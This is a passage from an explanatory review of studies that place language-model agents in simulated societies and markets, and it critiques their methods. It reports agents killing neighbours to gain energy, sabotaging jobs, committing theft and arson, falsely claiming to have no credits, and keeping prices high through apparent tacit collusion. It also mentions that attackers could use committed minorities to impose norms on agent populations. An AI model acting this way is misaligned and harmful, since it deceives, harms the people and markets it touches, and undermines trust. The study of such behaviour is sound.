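| No discussion | 133 / 143 | 21.0 / 21.4 | 20% / 23% |
| No memory | 117 / 116 | Little change | 57% / 58% |
| 6 jobs instead of 12 | 106 / 108 | 17.2 / 10.0 | 33% / 39% |

Without discussion, agents saved the energy they would have spent on recommendations and stayed active longer, but collisions rose sharply. Hansen and colleagues take the rise as evidence that discussion coordinates the group. Part of the rise probably comes from having more active agents. In the version without a size penalty, the agents still talked, all of them stayed active, and there were almost as many collisions. A fairer test would compare days with the same number of active agents.

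Halving the number of jobs had little effect on the small agents, which remained active throughout in the competitive condition. The researchers suggest that a shorter list was easier to process, and agents did spend less energy on their decisions. But the shortage was mild because each agent can attempt only one job a day. Six jobs were enough for five agents, and the two largest were often inactive. Offering two or three jobs would have forced the agents to share, compete or go without.

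In a final version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only the size-8 agent ever did this, four times across all the runs and only in the competitive condition. Holding back was also more profitable, because sabotage used up the agent's action for the day, which could otherwise earn up to 800 units. Recommendations let agents gain at others' expense while giving up less, and some seem to have used them this way. Competitive agents more often recommended the same job to several others while leaving themselves out, and some asked for donations even though everyone's goal was to keep their own energy. Hansen and colleagues present these patterns as possible dynamics that need further testing, since the models were small, each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

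### Sharing a resource that can run out

In the Energy Society, new jobs arrive each day no matter how many the agents took the day before. In a fishery, by contrast, catching more fish today leaves fewer to breed. This is the problem of the commons: each person gains by taking more of a shared resource, but everyone loses it if they all do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim to test language models on this problem. The agents play people fishing in one lake, shepherds sharing a pasture, or factory owners whose production causes pollution.

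Suppose a lake starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold, and the fish left after each monthly harvest double in number up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tons each every month forever, because the 50 tons left behind grow back to 100. If they each take 12 tons, or 20% more, 40 tons remain after the first harvest and grow to 80. The second harvest leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

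GovSim runs for up to 12 months and stops early if the resource collapses. Each month the agents choose their harvests simultaneously and then talk freely. The main measures are how long the resource lasts, the group's total earnings, how unequal those earnings are and how often agents take too much. Even a selfish agent that cares about its long-term income should leave enough fish for next month, so overfishing can result from poor planning as well as greed.

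*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that helps distinguish these explanations. Before the harvest, each agent is given the sustainable limit and a warning that the resource will shrink if everyone exceeds it. This information should help agents that overfish because they can't work out the consequences more than those that understand the consequences but want a larger share. The prompt also hints at fairness through the question of what would happen if everyone did the same, so any improvement couldn't be attributed to the arithmetic alone.

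Two studies from 2026 extend GovSim in different directions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* assigns relationships to the agents and, in groups of five, compares a fully connected network with a chain, a star and a tree. Every agent in a group runs on the same model, so a leader or an exploiter can't emerge just because one model is more capable. In the Energy Society, by contrast, agents differ in both model and size, so a small agent's generosity may be a trait of its particular model rather than a result of its size.

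*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes tests of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one of its games, all eight models averaged fewer than two surviving agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs lasted longest, at 10.8 rounds on average, with an average of 1.4 survivors. GPT-5.4 Nano had the most survivors, 1.6 on average, but its runs averaged 7.6 rounds and varied widely. Qwen 3.5 Flash's runs averaged 2.8 rounds and left no survivors.

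Larger models had more survivors than smaller ones in the Claude and Qwen families, but slightly fewer in the GPT and Mistral families, where the differences were well within the variation between runs. Reasoning did not prevent collapse here, but finding out whether it helped would require running the same models in the same game with reasoning switched off.

### Attack or share?

Long before language models, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell used a grid world called Sugarscape to study how simple programs compete for food. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a similar world. Moving uses two units of energy, staying put uses one, and a patch of food provides 50. An agent can share energy with a neighbour, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt sets no goal, but it includes the rule that an agent dies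 when its energy runs out, and it lists killing among the available actions.

In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side in a world without food, each with 20 units of energy. An agent that killed the other could gain at most 20 more steps of standing still. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and both Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The reported averages and standard deviations match six trials per model, so 83% means five trials out of six.

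Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from five in six trials to one in six. They suggest that its earlier aggression may have reflected "genuine survival instincts" rather than game-playing. The sample is too small to support this conclusion, since a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. The other models don't fit a simple pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's table shows the attacks stopping when the sentence was added, while its text describes the reverse.

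The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. Some models will kill a neighbour to gain energy when the prompt offers that option, but the results don't establish whether the model is protecting itself or continuing the kind of story that such a prompt suggests. Changing "attack and kill" to "attack" or "attack and eliminate" gave similar results, so that phrase probably didn't cause the attacks.

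Another test measured whether agents would risk death to follow an instruction. Agents had to fetch treasure from the north, and in one version the route crossed poison that the prompt described as lethal. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe. When the route crossed poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. Agents may have refused because they expected to die before delivering the treasure, rather than because they wanted to survive. Those that complied on the poison route advanced about 7 cells, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, so many may have died before reaching the treasure.

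### Separating scarcity from goals, memory and training

Instructions can affect a population's survival more than the food supply does. TerraLingua's creative version had the same scarce food as the standard one, but its populations lasted only 108 steps on average, barely longer than one lifespan. The agents wrote constantly, rarely looked for food and almost never reproduced, so most populations probably died out when their founders did. Removing the standard invitation for agents to choose their own goals hardly changed survival, but it cut the number of artifacts per agent by more than half.

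In the public TerraLingua world, an agent called "bad_troll" stole 20 units from a newcomer on its first day and left an artifact boasting about it. Cognizant presents the theft as behaviour that nobody designed. But the participants who introduce agents to that world also choose their names, and a name can work as an instruction. The theft may well reflect human steering, so it is weak evidence of how hunger affects agents.

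Memory had opposite effects in the two main simulations. More history shortened survival in TerraLingua, whereas removing memory in the Energy Society made agents overambitious. In the competitive condition, agents without memory chose hard jobs 57% of the time, compared with 38% for agents with it. Their results also varied more from run to run. The content of the memories may explain the difference. In the Energy Society, an agent sees its last ten actions and how each turned out, so it can learn which jobs it can do. In TerraLingua, it sees up to 20 old observations, which give the position of food relative to where the agent stood at the time. Once the agent has moved, those coordinates point to the wrong cells. Paolo and colleagues attribute the shorter survival to the burden of processing more text, but misleading text could have the same effect.

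The effect of cooperative training is harder to isolate, because the agents had it in every version of these worlds. Paolo and colleagues think it explains why their agents so rarely fought, and they added honesty and dominance traits to the prompts partly to counteract it. In the two-agent Sugarscape test, with the same prompt and no food, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in five of six. But these models differ in much more than their cooperative training. A more direct test would run the same world with two versions of one model, before and after the training that makes it helpful.

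The clearest evidence on scarcity comes from combining two of the Energy Society's comparisons, one of token prices and one of the goals agents were given. When tokens were cheap, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, under either goal. When tokens were expensive, the large agents ran out of energy under both goals, but the others donated only when a single sentence in the prompt told them to maximise the group's total.

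## How does the rest of the population change what an agent does?

In the Energy Society, a single sentence in the prompt determined whether agents helped one another. Other agents can also change what an agent does while its instructions stay the same. In the simplest experiments, agents try to choose the same word as a partner, and researchers can repeat this task thousands of times. In a much more complex experiment, researchers fill five copies of a simulated town with agents that run on different models.

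### Agreeing on a name

Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but each driver gains by doing what the others do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether language-model agents form conventions like this without being told to. They used the naming game, which other researchers had already run with simple programs and people.

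Most of the populations have 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. The names are usually single letters, listed in random order so that position can't favour any of them. Both agents gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points.

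The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, without mentioning a population, and the agent must say what Player 1 should pick. The agent therefore has reason to think it is playing one partner throughout, although its history comes from several. It has no incentive to bring the whole group to agreement and can't see whether the group has agreed.

With only two names, Q and M, we can work through a few rounds by hand, using the probabilities that Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Our example has four agents, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev. With no history, each picks almost at random, choosing M 50.8% of the time. Suppose Ann is paired with Ben, and Cara with Dev. Ann picks Q and Ben picks M, so both lose points. Cara and Dev both pick M and gain points.

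An agent that has just succeeded nearly always repeats its choice, and one that has just failed nearly always switches to its partner's. Ann now has a 95% chance of picking M, and Ben has a 99.5% chance of picking Q. If these two met again, they would probably swap choices and fail again. If Ann meets Cara and Ben meets Dev instead, Ann and Cara will probably match on M, but Ben and Dev will probably fail to match because Ben has switched to Q and Dev has stayed with M.

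| Agent | First interaction (own choice, partner's choice) | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Q, M | M, M | Almost 100% |
| Ben | M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| Cara | M, M | M, M | 99.9% |
| Dev | M, M | M, Q | 16% |

Three of the four now favour M. When two agents match, both are likely to use the same name with their next partners, who then see it more often and are more likely to adopt it.

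In the main experiment, where agents chose from ten letters, populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so by population round 15. (In the group's later work, a population round is as many interactions as there are agents.) Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Llama 3 populations of 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

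We can learn little about language models from agreement alone, because a much simpler program also converges. The program stores every word it hears and, after a match, drops all but the word that matched. Its success rate rises along much the same curve as the models'.

### A bias that appears only with a history

The choice of name is more surprising, because the letters are equally good and each should win about equally often. For each model, Ashery and colleagues compared the first choices of agents that had no history with the final choices of 40 populations.

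| Model | Agents with no history that chose M | Populations that settled on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time at first, but every population settled on M. This is a collective bias, in which a population favours one option more than its members do at the start.

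The bias comes from how the models respond to particular histories. In the worked example, Ben chose M, then Q, and failed both times. An agent with that history returns to M 85% of the time, while an agent that chose Q, then M, and failed both times returns to Q only 45% of the time. If the model treated the two letters alike, these figures would be equal. Averaged over the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M is 50.8% in the first interaction, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. M then succeeds more often, which leads more agents to repeat it.

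So the model had this preference all along, but an agent with an empty memory doesn't show it. Testers could find it in a single agent by giving the agent many different made-up histories, but they would have to guess which histories a group will produce. Ashery and colleagues' results therefore support their conclusion that developers should test models in groups as well as individually.

The evidence is much stronger for the Llama models than for Claude. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time. Llama 3 also showed no clear bias between F and J. F won 24 of 40 runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

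The training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant is not the only source of the bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without this training started out neutral between two random strings but chose one of them 63% of the time by its second interaction. However, this version hardly played the game, since it switched away from the less favoured string 53% of the time even after matching a partner on it. The result therefore doesn't show that a raw model would form conventions.

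### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

Most conventions in these experiments were stable once formed. To test how hard they were to change, Ashery and colleagues started populations in complete agreement on one name and then introduced a committed minority, agents that always use the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole population. M is the name that populations tend to settle on, and Q is the weaker one.

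| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The threshold of zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Llama 2 had the highest threshold, at two thirds of the population. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but these agents have no single threshold. Claude's equal thresholds fit the weak evidence that its populations prefer M.

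The figures are not strictly comparable across models. Llama 3's populations were twice as large, and its agents remembered three interactions instead of five, so they forgot the old convention sooner. The other models had to switch within 30 population rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Direct contact can explain only some of these changes. If five of 24 agents are committed, an ordinary agent meets one in about 22% of its interactions, or about one of the five interactions it remembers. If only one of 48 agents is committed, an ordinary agent meets it in about 2% of its interactions. The committed agent can then change the population only if the agents it converts go on to convert others.

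A committed minority matters more in an open environment than in a closed one. In a simulation, researchers decide how many committed agents to add, whereas on a platform where anyone can register agents, the number depends mainly on how much someone is willing to spend. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use tipping points to impose norms on populations of agents, though they tested this only with arbitrary names.

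Accounts of what the study shows range from narrow to broad. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes it as work on small populations in a theoretical setting. In the City St George's university announcement *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, Baronchelli says that AI now "negotiates, aligns, and sometimes disagrees over shared behaviours". That goes well beyond this experiment, whose agents exchange a single name per interaction and can't argue for it. The paper's own claims are more cautious, and it lists realistic social networks, mixtures of models and conventions with real social meaning as future work.

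### Why group size matters

Flint et al. took up the last of these and also varied the size of the population from two agents to more than 10,000. Running a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so they replaced the model with a table. With two names, each remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, since either player can choose either name. The number of possible histories of up to five interactions is therefore

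1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

Simulated agents chose names using stored probabilities, which had been extracted from the model for each name and each history. In tests, the results closely matched those from agents that called the model directly. Probabilities measured on a model in isolation are therefore enough to predict the collective bias, as long as they cover every history.

The study used eleven pairs of words, many of which refer to social groups, and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B from the Qwen family. In populations of 24, interaction affected the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

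- **Amplification.** Given "American" and "Mexican", GPT-4o and Llama agents initially leaned towards "Mexican", and their populations settled on it more often than the initial preference would suggest.
- **Creation.** Agents of both models had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Agents of both models initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their populations favoured "gay".

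The simple program that stores words can only amplify a preference its agents already have. A population can create or reverse a preference only if its agents' responses depend unevenly on their history, as Ben's did. Which word a population settles on also depends on the model. The four models had almost the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

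The agents are trying to match a partner and use the words as labels, so these results don't reveal opinions about the groups the words refer to. Flint et al. call the gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", but state that they don't mean a conflict with human values, the usual meaning of "misalignment" in AI safety.

Larger populations were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African" rather than "White".

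| Number of agents | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Adding agents had little further effect once the population reached 100. Going from 3 to 10 agents raised the figure by 12 percentage points, going from 10 to 100 added 26 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 added only 2.

In a small group, a few early matches can fill most agents' memories with one name before the model's slight preference has much effect. In a large group, these accidents mostly cancel out, while the preference acts in the same direction throughout the population. Population size can also change which name is the favourite. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000,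 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

For very large populations, chance can be left out altogether. If x_k is the share of agents whose memory contains history k, it changes over time as

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term removes agents whose history changes when they interact, and the second adds agents whose history becomes k. An agent with history i meets one with history j with a frequency proportional to x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has history k. Complete agreement on either name is a fixed point, where nothing changes. It is stable if the population returns to it after a few agents deviate.

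Adding agents can make a convention more certain, but it can also prevent one. For most combinations of model and word pair, a population that starts with empty memories settles on the favoured name, even where agreement on the other name would also be stable. For Llama choosing between "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, so large populations use both words indefinitely.

All agents in a population used the same model, and any two could meet. When agents also gave each other short reasons for their choices, populations still developed new biases, which grew stronger in larger populations, but Flint et al. say that reversal needs more testing in this setup. Many simulations have about ten agents, and chance still plays a large part at that size. More than a quarter of the GPT-4o populations that small settled on the less favoured name, so a single run could easily have been misleading.

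### Five towns and four models

The company Emergence AI built Emergence World, which had five towns of ten agents each. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The towns had the same map, rules, roles and starting resources, and each run was set to last 15 days.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. To recharge, it must go home and spend credits. It starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on which of them deserves a grant. It can also ask for credits or steal them. Akkil and colleagues gave the agents three kinds of persistent memory: a record of events, a diary and a list of relationships with other agents.

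The agents have more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places, such as research at the library and voting at the town hall. A proposal needs 70% support, and the proposer counts as a supporter, so it passes once six of the other nine agents vote for it. A successful proposal can change the constitution, redistribute credits or remove an agent, which counts as a death. The live weather and news follow the same schedule in all five towns, so they can't easily explain why the towns turned out differently.

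The table combines figures from the paper with crime totals from a company blog post by Akkil and colleagues. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0; all dead in about 4 days | Few proposals |
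| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0; all dead within 7 days | No votes |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favour |

Low crime did not ensure survival. Gemini's town had the most crimes but lost nobody, while GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes and died because they didn't do what was needed to stay alive. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

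The crime totals are approximate. For the mixed town, the blog post gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also gives two different counts, 28 and 56, for acts of arson by one agent, Flora. These discrepancies are too small to affect the contrast between 0 and 683, but they matter for smaller differences.

Proposals in Claude's town had a 98% approval rate. Akkil and colleagues call this a rubber stamp, and the prompt had specifically told agents not to vote for everything. The agents may have persuaded one another or gone along with the majority, but ten copies of one model may also have the same opinion to begin with. The study has no baseline without interaction to separate these explanations. The voting rules may also have hidden some dissent. The average proposal received 5.7 votes, and voting ended once six other agents were in favour, so up to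 three agents may have had no chance to object.

There was also more deception in Claude's town than one would expect from its crime count. The researchers used a language model to flag possible deception and checked the flags against the record of credits. They confirmed 18 cases in Claude's town, more than in any other. In nearly all of them, an agent asked for help and claimed to have no credits when it still had some. Grok's town had four confirmed cases but lasted only about four days, so both towns averaged roughly one a day. A false claim sent to five agents counts as five cases, so there were fewer separate incidents.

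### What changed in the mixed town?

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of actions that broke the rules in this town with the share in the town that had only that model.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
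| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The company's blog post makes the stronger claim that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

For Claude, this claim rests on three actions by one agent. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had been burning down buildings since the fourth day. By the tenth day, it had twice burned the home of Kade, a Claude agent. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent had none. The episode looks more like retaliation than a learned norm, since Kade targeted only the agent that had attacked it and did not continue. Nobody burned down homes in the all-Claude town, so the agents there never faced the same provocation. A better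 test would add a scripted arsonist to an all-Claude town. The platform can already simulate a rogue agent.

Grok's tenfold drop is a much larger change, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that a peaceful majority restrained its agents. But the roles Grok played also differed between the two towns. In Grok's own town, the violence began when the agent Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which hit back, and Flora soon joined in by stealing from Anchor. Agents have the same names and roles in every town, but in the mixed town Grok kept Blackbox while Gemini ran Anchor and Flora. Grok's rate in its own town also covers only about four days, when retaliation was constant.

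The researchers reply that violations depended on the model rather than the role. They note that Kade broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town, but only 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. This comparison keeps the role fixed but changes both the model and the other agents. Running several mixed towns in which the models swap roles would separate these two effects.

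Gemini's rate fell by about a fifth. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown, while the third Gemini agent committed three. With so few agents per model, one or two of them can largely determine the average.

Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation for the levelling off than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint.

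### Prompts that invited conflict

The towns' rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but parts of the prompts encouraged them. Agents had to maintain an "influence" level, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, followed by a note that physical violence was criminal. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and its description suggested physical confrontations. Blackbox's description included the instruction to "take what you can". The arson tool came with advice to use it only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which could encourage a model that is playing a character to use it.

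Akkil and colleagues respond that these tools exist to create moral dilemmas, and that they want to observe, among other things, whether agents use them. The prompts were the same in all five towns, so they don't explain why Gemini's agents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude's committed none, but they could explain much of the overall amount of crime. Models may also differ in how readily they treat such a town as fiction, which would affect their crime rates and make those rates a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere.

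The researchers chose cheaper versions of the companies' models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, so the study doesn't rank the companies' best models. The researchers describe the four models as matched by cost, but the match is loose because Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, while Flash, Fast and mini are names for small, fast models. Grok also ran in a version that doesn't reason before answering, which may have contributed to its rapid retaliation.

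Each town's published figures come from one run. Akkil and colleagues say that the overall outcome was consistent across repeat runs, although the numbers varied. This makes it unlikely that Grok's collapse or Claude's stability was due to chance, but readers can't judge how much the smaller differences vary by chance without seeing the other runs. Akkil and colleagues explicitly avoid causal claims about the models.

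Press coverage was less cautious. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called the results a cautionary tale for companies starting to let AI run whole business processes. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers say the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation doesn't fit Grok's town, where agents threw the first punches within hours and five had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

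The company concludes that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that software should make certain actions impossible. Removing the arson tool would have prevented arson in every town, whichever model the agents used. It would not have stopped Claude's agents from falsely claiming to be out of credits, because they did that in ordinary messages.

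## How do the rules of a simulated market shape its agents?

Markets allow finer rule changes than taking a tool away from every agent in a town, because economists have several standard ways of organising trade and can calculate the best result the traders could reach. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave language-model agents the same payoffs and goals in every market and changed only the rules of trade.

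### One economy, five sets of rules

Each market has four buyers and four sellers, who can each trade one unit per period. The unit is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the four buyers, and it costs the four sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85 to supply. A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how the two divide it. The largest possible surplus comes from trades between the three keenest buyers and the three cheapest sellers:

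(100 + 90 + 70) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 120

Efficiency is the surplus the agents create, as a percentage of 120. At any price from 65 to 70, three buyers and three sellers are willing to trade, so a competitive market should settle in that range. Chupilkin also measures how far prices fall outside that range. Agents know only their own value or cost and the public record of earlier periods.

The table averages over four models, each of which played ten markets of five periods under each set of rules.

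| Market | How agents trade | Efficiency | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price; software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive one at a time and accept the best standing offer, post their own or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offer | Sellers post prices, then each buyer picks one or passes | 66.5% | 1.52 |
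| Posted bid | Buyers post prices, then each seller picks one or passes | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs; each side names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least the ask | 56.4% | 1.91 |

In the posted-offer market, buyers choose at the same time, so if all four pick the cheapest seller, only one gets that seller's unit. The side that posted prices got less of the surplus. When sellers posted, they set prices so low that buyers received 83.7% of it, and when buyers posted, they bid so high that they kept only 14.3%.

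Bilateral bargaining had the lowest efficiency, but its prices were the closest to the competitive range, so a researcher who looked only at prices would have rated it best. Some of the inefficiency was unavoidable because agents were paired at random. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade had made one, the average surplus would have been only about 101, or 84% of the maximum. The agents lost another 28 percentage points by naming prices that didn't overlap.

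The effect of the rules also depended on the model.

| Market | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Posted offer | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted bid | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

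The models' averages over all five markets range from 57% (Claude) to 81% (GPT-5), a narrower spread than the 56% to 89% between markets. The rules account for about 32% of the variation among the 20 figures in the table, and the models for about 22%. The remaining 46% comes from particular combinations of model and rules, and from chance.

With every model, the call market outperformed both posted-price markets and bilateral bargaining, so its advantage can reasonably be attributed to the rules. The continuous double auction's ranking varied by model, from best for Claude to worst for Gemini. The experiment used only one set of values and costs and had no human traders for comparison.

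### Model traders and human traders

In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith found that people in a double auction soon traded close to the competitive price, even though they knew only their own price limits. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language-model agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had limits from $0.75 to $3.25, and a competitive market would settle on six trades at $2.00. In each of five rounds, software gave randomly chosen agents up to 300 turns. On its turn, an agent could improve on the best standing bid or ask, or accept the other side's best offer.

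Price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from the competitive price P₀, as a percentage of it:

dispersion = 100 × (standard deviation of prices around P₀) / P₀

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human traders | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 72% |
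| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 67% |

The human figures come from a single group, while the model figures are averages of ten runs. Even so, no model came close to human dispersion, and only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily the way people did. It was the smallest of the three models, but Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to test the effect of size.

GPT-5.4 traded so little because its agents kept improving offers by one cent at a time and rarely accepted one until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. If the best bid is $0.75 and the best ask is $3.25, closing the gap this way takes 250 of the 300 turns. Gemini's agents accepted offers when the gap was still about $0.50. The inefficiency therefore came from the combination of the model's bidding habit and the market's limit on turns. In Chupilkin's double auction, agents get only one turn per period, so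 they can't approach a price gradually, and GPT-5 reached 89% efficiency there. This comparison is only a hint, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

### High prices without an agreement

Firms that agree to keep prices high are colluding, which competition law generally forbids. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high without any agreement, because it expects that if it cuts its price, its rivals will cut theirs too.

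This example uses figures from Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Four firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 to make. At the competitive price of 1.33, no firm can gain by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. The firms' joint profit is highest at 2.05, the monopoly price.

| Prices | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|
| All charge 1.33 | 0.08 |
| All charge 2.05 | 0.20 |
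| One firm cuts to 1.50, the others stay at 2.05 | 0.34 for the firm that cuts, 0.08 for each of the others |

In a single round, cutting the price pays. Suppose, however, that the rivals then charge 1.33 for good. After two rounds, the firm that cut has earned 0.42, slightly more than the 0.40 it would have earned otherwise. After three rounds it has 0.50 instead of 0.60. If the firm values each round at δ times the one before, it does better to keep the high price when

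0.20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ / (1 − δ)

which holds if δ is at least 0.54. High prices can therefore last among patient firms, provided that the threat of retaliation is credible.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like this one and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, and small changes to the prompt changed how high the prices went. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents given one version of the prompt wrote more about sustaining prices, while agents given the other wrote more about undercutting.

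Lee tested four of the companies' cheapest models, which used little or no reasoning. Each mix of sellers had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The collusion index is 0 when average profit equals the competitive benchmark and 1 when it equals the monopoly benchmark.

| Model used by all four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
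| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |

The market and the prompt were the same in all four cases, so the differences come from the models. GPT-5 nano's index is negative because of overpricing, not fierce competition. In most runs, its prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both buyers and sellers.

These prices don't fit the theory of tacit collusion very well, because the agents mostly didn't retaliate when undercut. In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering their own price. After that, they did so about a fifth of the time and rarely changed their prices at all. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. Inertia probably explains part of what looks like collusion.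 Struski and colleagues also argue that high prices are evidence of collusion only if the agents would otherwise have reached the competitive price, and in their double auctions agents often didn't.

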